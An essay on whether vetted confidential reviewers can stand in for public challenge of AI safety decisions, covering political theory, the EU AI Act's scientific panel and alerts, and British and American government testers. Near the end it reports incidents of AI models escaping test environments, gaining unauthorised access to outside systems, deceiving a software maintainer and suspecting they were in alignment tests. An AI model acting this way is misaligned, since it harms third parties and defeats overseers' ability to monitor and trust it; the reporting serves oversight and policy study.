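# Can vetted reviewers with confidential access replace public challenge to AI safety judgments?

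## What public challenge does, and what a cleared reviewer is meant to replace

Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments now run their own tests. Much of the resulting evidence stays confidential because publishing it could help an attacker or reveal a company's methods to competitors. A common remedy is to show the evidence to a *cleared reviewer*, an outsider who has been vetted or has accepted a duty of confidentiality, and who then reports a conclusion. The reviewer stands in for *public contestation*, the power of people outside a decision to learn its reasons, challenge them and get an answer. Courts and regulators had to consider whether this substitute works long before AI developers did.

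Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe to release because it gives no real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The decisive evidence is a set of transcripts in which biologists tried to get such help. An outsider might want to read them, since the testers may have given up early or the company may have set a lenient pass mark. But the transcripts show which steps the model gets right, so publishing them would give readers a partial manual. The company instead invites a virologist, who signs a confidentiality agreement, studies the transcripts for two weeks and publishes a page saying she agrees. One outsider has now tested the decision in private, but everyone else must rely on her conclusion because they can't read the transcripts.

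### When unelected experts may decide

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) offers a way to judge such arrangements that is favourable to experts. He wants to take some decisions out of politicians' hands. Electoral commissions draw constituency boundaries in many countries because politicians have a stake in where the boundaries fall, and he would extend the idea to sentencing guidelines and to spending in marginal seats. He objects to arbitrary power, which its holder can use against people without having to justify it by interests they share. The problem remains even if the holder is benevolent, because people still depend on that benevolence.

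Unelected bodies escape the charge if they work inside what Pettit calls a "republic of reasons". They must state their reasons. People who object need a way to argue that the reasons are of the wrong sort (for example, that they serve a faction) or do not support the decision. A forum such as a court, tribunal, parliamentary committee or public gathering must review the decision fairly and effectively. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit adds that the people who hear a challenge must be separate from those who made the decision.

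In *Republican Policing*, Smith applies the theory to the police and explains that the forum owes an objector a proper hearing and an appropriate reply, though the objector need not win. Under what Pettit calls the "tough luck" test, the loser should be able to attribute the result to imperfect institutions working amid disagreement, and not to a hostile will that no one can influence.

Pettit compares citizens who can challenge decisions to the editors of a newspaper. Editors reject or amend some articles, which he calls interventional control. They also have inhibitory control, because writers censor themselves when they know who will read the draft. When editors leave an article unchanged, they still share responsibility for it because they could have stopped it, which Pettit calls virtual control. So silence is evidence of approval only when people could have objected. Smith uses police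 searches to illustrate that agreement can also be weak evidence of approval. Los Angeles police asked to search more than 30,000 cars in 2006, and drivers agreed over 98 per cent of the time. In Ohio, where 90 to 95 per cent agreed, motorists told a researcher that they thought they had no choice. Similarly, if nobody may read the evidence behind a safety finding, a lack of objections does little to show that the finding is sound.

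Pettit's theory has a place for something like a cleared reviewer. He distinguishes arrangements that facilitate challenge, such as courts and ombudsmen, from those that forestall it by making bad decisions rarer, such as auditors and statisticians. Good auditors leave citizens with fewer abuses to complain about, but nothing in the theory justifies closing the ombudsman's office because the auditors are competent.

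Some critics think even this concedes too much to experts. Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, objects that Pettit leaves no role in democracy for "the people" as an actor that could transform its own political order. Cristina Lafont, who defends a more participatory ideal, attacks "expertocratic shortcuts" and the "blind deference" they require of citizens. Pettit's standard is therefore fairly lenient, and a system of cleared reviewers that fails it would hardly satisfy his critics.

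The theory is about states, and the company in the example is not one. It applies directly once a regulator relies on the company's evidence, because a public authority has then made a decision. It applies less directly to a purely private release. Smith describes the theory's underlying ideal as freedom from being at the mercy of another, which the state must protect against private threats as well as its own officials. People exposed to a pandemic risk that a company has judged acceptable are at its mercy in a fairly literal sense.

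### Three grounds for secrecy

Companies and governments often call information "sensitive" without distinguishing between kinds. The virologist's file could easily contain three kinds, which justify different amounts of withholding.

*Hazard information* would help someone cause serious harm if it became public. The case for secrecy is strongest here, because a recipe for a virus stays dangerous for years and nobody can take it back once it is out. That is a reason to withhold the steps that the model got right, but not obviously a reason to withhold how many attempts the testers made, what score would have blocked the release, or who chose that score.

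People can work out a secret by combining fragments of it. In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of how governments keep secrets, Pozen (2010) imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. Once a newspaper reports that the United States is considering some covert action against some foreign leader, thousands of people can pool what they know and home in on the plan. A developer therefore has an honest reason to withhold some of the information surrounding a dangerous detail, as well as the detail itself. It can also use that reason as an excuse to withhold far more, and the two look alike to outsiders.

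A *trade secret* is commercially valuable information that a company keeps from its rivals, such as the method by which it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Publication would cost the company money, but a legislature can weigh that loss against public safety in the ordinary way. The size of the loss depends on who sees the method and when. A regulator or an academic with no tie to a competitor does little damage by seeing it, and next year it may be common knowledge. Pozen rejects the idea that a government owns its information as a private citizen might. A company does own its secrets, so the property argument is stronger here, but it still falls well short of showing that the company may impose a risk on other people and keep the evidence about that risk to itself.

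Commercial reasons for withholding evidence can be hard to distinguish from concerns that publishing it would be hazardous. For example, Anthropic redacted a 2026 assessment by the outside evaluator METR, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

Another reason for confidentiality is that if test questions become public, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory. Kerckhoffs' principle in computer security, as a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2025) explains it, is to keep the key secret but never depend on keeping the algorithm secret, partly because a key is easy to change. In a safety test, the questions are like the key. The scoring rules, pass mark and number of attempts are closer to the algorithm, and a test that works only while those stay hidden is a poor test. The parallel is loose, since a computer can generate a new key almost instantly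 and a biologist may need weeks to write new questions. But it does suggest that testers can publish a set of questions once they retire it, unless the questions are also hazardous.

Pozen measures the depth of a secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. By those measures, a hazard may justify limiting access to a handful of readers, with no release date. Commercial value justifies excluding competitors, but many other people could still read the material. Test security mostly justifies delay. A company that cites all three reasons for withholding a whole document has not yet justified withholding any particular page.

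### The substitution argument

People who rely on cleared reviewers seldom write out the reasoning behind the practice. It seems to go roughly like this:

1. People exposed to a serious risk from an AI model are entitled to challenge the decision to release it.
2. A proper challenge requires the evidence behind the decision.
3. Some of that evidence would do serious harm if the company published it.
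4. A competent person who is independent of the company can examine the evidence under confidentiality rules without causing that harm.
5. Such a person has examined it and agrees with the decision. In short, *someone independent checked*.
6. Therefore *the public's challenge has been met*.

Premises 1 to 3 are largely sound where the evidence is hazard information, though premise 3 is often doubtful for trade secrets. Premises 4 and 5 are factual claims whose truth varies from case to case. For example, a reviewer may depend on the company for income, or see only the transcripts that the company selected. Even if they hold completely, the conclusion does not follow, because the step from 5 to 6 also requires the premise that checking the evidence is all the public would have done with it.

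Pozen's argument can be used to defend the step. If the CIA tells a few Justice Department lawyers about its assassination plot, the public still knows nothing. But the lawyers have different training and a duty to enforce the law, so they may well object, and the plot has now come before a review mechanism that elected officials set up in a public process. He concludes that this makes the connection between the secret and the people a little more robust, and the exercise of authority a little less arbitrary. The gain does seem small, and it also depends on who the lawyers are and to whom they owe their duties. If a company picks a reviewer who shares its outlook and answers to nobody else, one more person knows the secret, but its connection to the public is hardly stronger.

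A favourable review can do some harm, because telling people that independent experts have looked at an issue could quiet objections the experts never considered. Smith reports a similar criticism from the legal scholar Monica Bell, that police reforms built around courtesy and respect may leave people with a vague sense of just treatment while more basic questions of justice go unexamined.

But full publication would not be enough by itself either. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation on secrecy and self-government, argues that mandatory disclosure rarely suffices and proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustifiable secrecy. Perhaps nobody with the skill to understand the transcripts would read them. A fair assessment would compare a cleared reviewer's work with what outsiders would actually accomplish if they had the documents, which would sometimes be very little.

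### Secrets under public rules

Political theorists have studied a version of this problem in government. Some policies that citizens would approve of work only if nobody announces them, so officials cannot ask for approval without spoiling the policy. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1999) examines this problem in *Democratic Secrecy*. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two justifications for secrecy in Thompson's essay: that it is necessary, and that there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". *Second-order publicity* requires public debate about the rules and grounds for keeping something secret, even if the secret itself is not revealed.

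Pozen describes the idea in three stages. At Time One, the public decides how much transparency to give up, and of what kinds. At Time Two, officials act under that rule, out of public view. The public may have to wait until Time Three to evaluate them. An AI version might begin with a statute that lets developers withhold hazard information from safety reports, names the body that judges whether a passage qualifies, and sets a date for review.

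This works only if people know there is a secret. Thompson and Amy Gutmann, in a 1996 book that Pozen discusses, call a secret *shallow* when citizens know that somebody is withholding information but not what it is, and *deep* when its existence is hidden from them. A company that says it is withholding forty transcripts of virus tests keeps a shallow secret, and outsiders can press it for more. If it ran a second test, got a bad result and never mentioned it, outsiders wouldn't know to ask. Pozen treats the distinction as a matter of degree. He also doubts that a people can consent to deep secrecy, because they would be giving up any means of learning about, checking or influencing what officials do. A cleared reviewer can help here by saying in public that the second test exists, which has little to do with her expertise.

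An older source of the idea is Immanuel Kant's publicity principle, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general rule behind it, could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test is hypothetical and applies only to the maxim, so an action can pass it and still be kept secret. The philosopher David Luban responds on practical grounds that officials are most likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity when there is a real chance those policies will be made public.

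It also matters who writes the rules. Mokrosinska argues that because people disagree about what information they need, political decision-making has to settle the question, and that a freedom-of-information law therefore defines a legitimate area of secrecy as well as a right of access. A company's own disclosure policy, however sensible, lacks this legitimacy because it does not come from a political process.

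Even a good public rule has to be applied at Time Two. The legislature may have agreed that developers can withhold hazard information, but somebody still has to check whether these forty transcripts are hazardous or merely embarrassing. This is probably the task that best suits a cleared reviewer, and it is much smaller than the role she would have under the substitution argument.

### What challenge supplies

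If checking is not all that the public would do with the evidence, it helps to say what else there is.

The first thing public challenge does is find errors, and the virologist may well do this better than the public. She can see that the testers phrased their questions badly or stopped too soon. But like any single reader, she may miss things, such as a statistical mistake that a statistician would quickly catch, and no statistician will happen upon it if the evidence is closed.

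Finding an error does no good unless someone corrects it, so challenge also has to force an answer. A public objection does this partly because its audience can see whether the company replies. A confidential memo has no audience, so it exerts pressure only if the company has a duty to respond or the reviewer may say publicly that it didn't. Public challenge also influences companies before anyone objects, through the same inhibiting effect that a newspaper editor has. A company that expects hostile readers will probably prepare its evidence differently from one that expects a single courteous reviewer.

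People who agree on every fact can still differ in their values and interests. Pozen gives the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. It may be uniquely able to estimate the health effects of disclosing information about a virus early or late, but it has no special expertise in weighing those effects against everything else at stake. Pettit counts the complaints of particular groups among legitimate public reasons, for instance that a measure will make life difficult for people who are poor or who live in rural areas. The virologist can confirm that the model scored below the company's danger threshold, but her opinion on whether that threshold is acceptable, and to whom, carries no more authority than a nurse's or a farmer's.

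Finally, public challenge gives people standing, which means the decision-maker owes them an account. Pettit's ideal state must reason with its citizens, so even those who lose an argument have had the chance to make it. A reviewer can raise other people's objections, but those people still get no hearing of their own. They can only accept or distrust the verdict, which is close to what Lafont means by blind deference. Courts have tried to reduce this problem with special advocates, lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who cannot. Sometimes the affected person also receives a *gist*, a summary that tells them enough to answer the case.

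A reviewer may therefore be excellent at finding errors and useless for everything else, or may have modest technical skill and a strong right to a reply. Five questions bring out which of these an arrangement provides:

1. *Who chose the reviewer?* A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a sympathetic one. Even a tough reviewer may drift towards the interests of the body under review through money, career, access or shared outlook, a process known as *capture*.
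2. *What could they see?* Someone who reads only the transcripts that the company selected can vouch for the selection and no more. Deep secrets are the hardest case, because the reviewer will not know what to request.
3. *What could they say in public?* A conclusion without reasons gives outsiders nothing to argue with. If the company can strike out passages, readers need to know on which of the three grounds it did so, and whether the conclusion rests on what is missing.
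4. *Who had to answer them?* The reviewer may have found a serious flaw and told the right person. It matters whether that person could simply thank her and go ahead.
5. *Could an outsider reopen the matter?* New evidence turns up, and some of the people who bear the risk will have objections that never occurred to the reviewer. They need somewhere to take them, and a body there, separate from the company, that has to reply.

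## The EU AI Act's scientific panel and its confidentiality rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for cleared reviewers. It also places extra duties on the developer of a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the category for the most capable general models. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer of a model in this category must test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

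The detailed evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, while the public gets a summary at most. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who may read some of the evidence under a duty of secrecy and can warn the Office about a dangerous model. If the virologist in the earlier example sat on this panel, a public authority would have appointed her, rather than the company whose transcripts she read.

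### How the Commission chose the panel

Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission selects the panel's members, who must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of every AI provider. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, adopted in March 2025, caps the panel at 60 members and requires a public call for applicants. Each country in the European Economic Area gets between one and three members if suitable people apply, and nationals of those countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

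The Commission closed its call in September 2025. Shortly afterwards, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) described the panel as one of Europe's most influential bodies for digital governance, although in law it only advises. The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. According to the Commission's page on the panel, most work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

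Under the independence test in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission barred anyone who worked for an AI provider, or had a contract with one, when they applied or at any time during their term. The implementing regulation may be looser, since it can be read as ruling out only ties that could affect a member's independence. Candidates may have worked for a developer in the past, but they have to declare it. On the form, they must list employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory board roles and research funding from the previous five years, including money that went to their research group. They must also declare current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints.

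This means that readers can check the Commission's choices. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before their release. Neither fact disqualifies them, and a panel with no inside experience of a leading developer would probably be worse at its job. But the rule covers only contracts that experts hold personally. An expert whose employer does a lot of work for developers could have much the same interest in staying on good terms with them.

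Developers do not pay the panel's members. The Commission pays members it appoints to lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requested, and it reimburses travel. A member who starts work on a warning unprompted is not paid for that work.

Article 68 also forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but in practice they depend a good deal on the AI Office. The Office and the Commission's in-house science service jointly run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission decides who works on which task. Dependence on the Commission therefore seems a bigger worry than capture by developers, especially for a member who hopes for a second term.

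### What the members must keep secret

Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including panel members. They must protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They must also protect inspections, investigations and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. These categories could cover hazard information, commercial secrets and unused test questions.

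The protection for trade secrets has an exception for disclosures allowed by the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive. These include disclosures made in exercising free expression and those that reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. A panel member would be unwise to rely on this exception, because members also sign a declaration of confidentiality under the implementing regulation, which has no such exception, and an EU treaty binds them to professional secrecy even after they leave.

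Article 78's other exceptions let authorities exchange information, issue warnings, meet their duties under criminal law and share material with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. The exception for warnings matters most to the public because it prevents the Commission from citing Article 78 as a reason to stay silent about a model it believes to be dangerous, although it does not oblige the Commission to speak. The authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion limits the damage from a leak, but it may leave no file for anyone who wants to reopen the case years later.

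The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". These exceptions match the reasons for secrecy rather poorly. They don't mention dangerous technical information, so the steps for making a virus could apparently be withheld only as a strategic interest. Trade secrets are exempt without anyone having to weigh them against public safety, even though the case for withholding them is weaker.

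The Commission's call for applicants contains a better general rule, alongside the same list of exceptions. The rule permits secrecy only where publication would harm an interest listed in Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. Under that article, an overriding public interest in disclosure outweighs commercial secrecy but not secrecy for public security. However, of the two texts, only the implementing regulation is binding.

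### One alert, from suspicion to decision

The panel's main power is the *qualified alert*, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for the systemic-risk category. Suppose a few members suspect that a newly released model gives real help with making a virus.

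1. *They gather what they can.* Members may begin an alert on their own initiative, using published research and their own tests of the released model. The public sees nothing of this.
2. *They ask for the company's transcripts.* The request has to come from a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead the task, and a third of the panel (20 people) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the work can't go ahead without the documents and that the request covers no more than it needs. The AI Office weighs this against the company's trade secrets. It has two weeks, counted from when the request is complete, and can ask for more details first. If it refuses, it must give the panel reasons. It also reports such requests to the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The public still sees nothing.
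3. *The Commission writes to the company.* Under Article 91, its letter must state the purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Outsiders learn of the letter if the Commission or the company chooses to mention it.
4. *Three people read the answer.* The rapporteur and two contributors get access for a limited time through a secure system. Before that, the rapporteur must promise to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how they will protect it.
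5. *The panel votes.* At least 31 of the 60 members must support the alert, so at least 28 of the people voting for it won't have read the transcripts. The regulation does not provide for a public vote.
6. *The AI Office decides.* It again has two weeks from receiving a complete alert. It can open an investigation, after informing the Board, or close the alert. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, envisages alerts that "trigger follow-ups", but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers and need not.
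7. *Experts test the model.* Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this, including panel members, and can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code. Here too the public depends on an announcement.
8. *The Commission acts.* Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company has a right to be heard first. Everyone would notice a recall, but perhaps not a change to the model's safeguards.

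The experts in step 7 could see far more than outside testers usually do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, explain that most outside testers get *black-box* access, which lets them only send a model questions and read its answers. Access to the model's internal workings can help testers find a hidden backdoor, or an ability that the model does not show in ordinary use. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer such tests to take place on the developer's premises, but considered that unfeasible in 2025. The alternative is remote testing, which creates a risk that someone steals the model.

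If the Office closes an alert, the public might never learn of it. The implementing regulation requires the Office to explain why it refuses to request documents, but not why it closes an alert. It is also unclear whether the secretariat must publish alerts, because its duty to publish covers "opinions or recommendations", and the Commission's call lists qualified alerts separately from both. The Office could easily fix this by publishing the date, broad type of risk and outcome of each alert, which would hardly help an attacker or a rival company.

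### What the panel can do that the public cannot

The best argument for the panel is that it can help legally compel a company to disclose information. Readers of a company's published safety summary may notice that a test is missing, but no amount of public debate can force the company to hand over the results. Twenty panel members can get those results if the AI Office is willing to demand them. On this point, the panel improves on public challenge rather than merely replacing it.

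The panel should also be good at finding errors. The Commission recruited for eight areas of expertise, from biological misuse to the measurement of computing power, and developers had no say in who was selected. The implementing regulation gives developers no right to redact the panel's opinions. The arrangement also does fairly well on second-order publicity, because elected legislators debated the Act and anyone can read the rules on who can see which information.

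The panel is much weaker at forcing an answer. If it believes the AI Office has been too lenient with a company, its alert goes to that same office, so the panel lacks the separate forum that Pettit requires. A member who thinks the Office wrongly closed an alert may have no lawful way to explain why in public, because the explanation would probably draw on confidential material.

The panel's sixty experts also have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has a separate Advisory Forum, with members from companies, civil society and universities, but the implementing regulation gives it no role in alerts. Outside groups can take part only through a stakeholder hearing, which the chair may arrange if at least three panel members ask. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.

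### The evaluators that companies choose

The panel will probably examine few models closely. Most outside testing happens when a company brings in an evaluator before release, which the Act does not require. The rules for this testing are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can show that they comply with the Act by following it.

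A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to have qualified independent external evaluators test its models for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the company financially or operationally and reaches conclusions free of the company's control. The evaluator must also know the subject, have good security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company still chooses the evaluator and may pay for the work.

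The company can do without an outside evaluator in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. Roughly, the company must find that the new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests and that no other known difference would raise the risk. The second is when the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

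Both exceptions are sensible, since a full outside review of a trivial update is pointless, and so is a review by someone incompetent. But the company judges whether its new model is similar enough to the old one, and qualified evaluators may be scarce in fields such as virology. In the safety report it sends to the AI Office, the company must justify not using an outside evaluator or explain why it chose the one it did. The Office can therefore object to a weak justification, but the public doesn't get the full report.

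The Code provides for a public summary of each safety report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms. A company may leave out material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require a redaction statement, so a reader who notices a gap can't tell whether the company left the material out for security or commercial reasons.

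The Code allows more openness about testing after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not endangering public safety. A company may delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. An evaluator admitted this way can say much more in public than a panel member can, though the company sets the admission criteria.

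### What an outsider can do

Suppose a nurse reads the summary of a safety report and thinks the company's threshold for help with making viruses is far too high. She could raise her objection in several places, but none is quite meant for people like her.

The Act gives a formal right to complain about general-purpose models to *downstream providers*, companies that build someone else's model into their own products. Under Article 89, they can tell the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules, giving facts and reasons. They may know the model well, but their business depends on its developer. The article sets no deadline for a reply. The Office has since opened other channels. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The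 nurse could presumably use the complaint tool, but submitting a web form doesn't give the nurse a right to a reasoned answer.

She could instead ask for the documents. Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can request a document that the Commission holds, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, and must reconsider a refusal if the applicant asks. It can refuse on grounds of public security, even if there is a strong public interest in disclosure. It can also refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must release any parts of the document that these exceptions do not cover.

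In principle this is close to the ideal, because the Commission must give specific grounds for each passage it withholds. But the EU courts have let it presume that disclosing whole classes of file, such as those on mergers and state aid, would do harm, without examining each document. The Commission could well ask for the same treatment for investigations under the AI Act. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled refusals to release safety studies on the weedkiller glyphosate, but it relied on a special rule about emissions into the environment.

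If the Commission refuses twice, she can complain to the European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects to investigate maladministration. She doesn't need to show that the decision affects her more than anyone else. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's file, including confidential parts, and so becomes another cleared reviewer, but one who can criticise the Commission in a public report and make non-binding recommendations.

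The nurse can challenge the refusal of documents in court, because the Commission addressed that decision to her, but she very probably cannot challenge its decision on the model itself. To challenge a decision addressed to somebody else, a person must show that it concerns her directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, individual concern has meant that the decision affects her because of some quality that sets her apart from everyone else. The more people a risk threatens, the harder this is to show. In the *Carvalho* case, families from several countries challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak, and in 2021 the Court of Justice confirmed that they had no standing, even though climate change affected each of them. A pandemic risk does even less to set one person apart from others.

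People who lack standing in the EU courts can sometimes sue a national authority and have the national court refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. That route is of little use here because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so there is usually no national decision to challenge. If the Commission orders a recall, the company has a right to be heard beforehand and to challenge the order in court afterwards. People exposed to the risk have neither right if the Commission reviews the same evidence and does nothing.

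EU law doesn't have to work this way. In environmental matters, it lets qualifying campaign groups demand that an institution review its own decisions, and sue if they are dissatisfied with the reply. A similar right for groups concerned with AI safety would let them pursue the nurse's objection without anyone reading the transcripts.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

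The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, counts 11 changes, including delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, and finds that they rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The amendments appear to have left the panel intact. In September the Commission's online text of Article 90 still included both grounds for an alert, and in November the Commission still described the panel as based on Article 68 and the 2025 implementing regulation.

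The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). She didn't say which companies had received the requests.

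Two incidents that summer made these questions more pressing. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. This is some evidence for the best argument in the panel's favour, since a public authority could ask for more when voluntary disclosure was not enough.

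The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the loss of control over models, and then contributed questions to the requests. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission didn't say whether the panel would read the answers, and it mentioned no qualified alert. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly what the panel asked, but not what the companies replied.

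In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this statement new in connection with actual incidents. But the steps reported up to the start of December were all requests for information. Critics doubt that the Office can do much more with its present staff. The New York Times put its AI safety unit at only about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity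 to verify those declarations.

The Act's reach is also uncertain. The New York Times reported that it generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reported that breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty to report. If so, the panel might never hear of them. Herbosch appears to be a member of the panel, so the duty of secrecy evidently leaves members free to criticise the law in public, as long as they argue from public facts.

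## Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States

Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States run their own tests on new models, often before release. They generally need the developer's agreement to get access to a model, whereas the EU's scientific panel reads evidence that companies are legally required to supply. The testers are in effect cleared reviewers, paid with public money and working for ministers who answer to voters.

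### How the British institute gets access

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and is not a regulator. It can't demand access to a model or block a release, and developers give it access under voluntary agreements.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes the access its testers need. They want a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, the ability to switch off its other safeguards and train it further, and regular talks with the company's own evaluation staff, including about internal results. Testers need this access because a model's refusals can hide what it could do for someone who gets round them. It is far more than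 black-box access, and a company could decline any part of it.

In that first year the institute tested models for help with chemical and biological misuse, for hacking, and for the ability to act without supervision. It also tested effects on society, such as manipulation, and the strength of safeguards. It planned to start with automated tests, which take a week or two including the report. Staff would then test by hand where results were worrying, and experts would study the most worrying results for several weeks. Some of these longer studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search.

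Before the testers receive a model, they write down their methods and draft the report, including the headline claims they expect to make. This makes it harder for a team working against a release date to shift its standards. If the institute published these plans after each release, outsiders could check whether it had followed them.

The institute also warned that the science was too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. So when a company says at a launch that the institute tested its model, this does not mean the institute approved it.

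### What it publishes and what it keeps

The institute gives developers its test results before they release a model, so that they can fix weak safeguards. It publishes research papers, some of the results and Inspect, the software it built to run its tests. Letting anyone use Inspect roughly follows the Kerckhoffs principle of publishing the method while protecting the key.

The institute keeps the most sensitive material even from the companies. It wants guarantees that developers won't log its questions, and it tries to tell them enough to trust a result without revealing its full methodology. Within the institute, only people on a named list can see a given set of material, and staff use code names for each company and each pre-release test. After its first year, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security, and in the worst case neither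 the company nor the public would learn of them.

Most of this secrecy has an obvious basis in hazard, trade secrets or test security. But outsiders can't see how much the institute has withheld, or for which of these reasons.

The institute has been fairly frank in its recent publications, however. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The episode was also embarrassing for the institute, which had run the test with internet access on.

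On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network and that its own setup error had given the models extra access. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. This finding is awkward for Anthropic, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being watched.

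These reports are good evidence that a government tester can name a company's product and publish unfavorable findings about it. They also give reasons, so outsiders can argue about whether the scenarios were realistic. But the institute and the companies agreed on the main points. Anthropic condemned its model's conduct, and the institute thought the network result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Publishing a finding that a company's safety claim was wrong, over the company's objection, would be a harder test of independence.

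### The American centre stops publishing

The American counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

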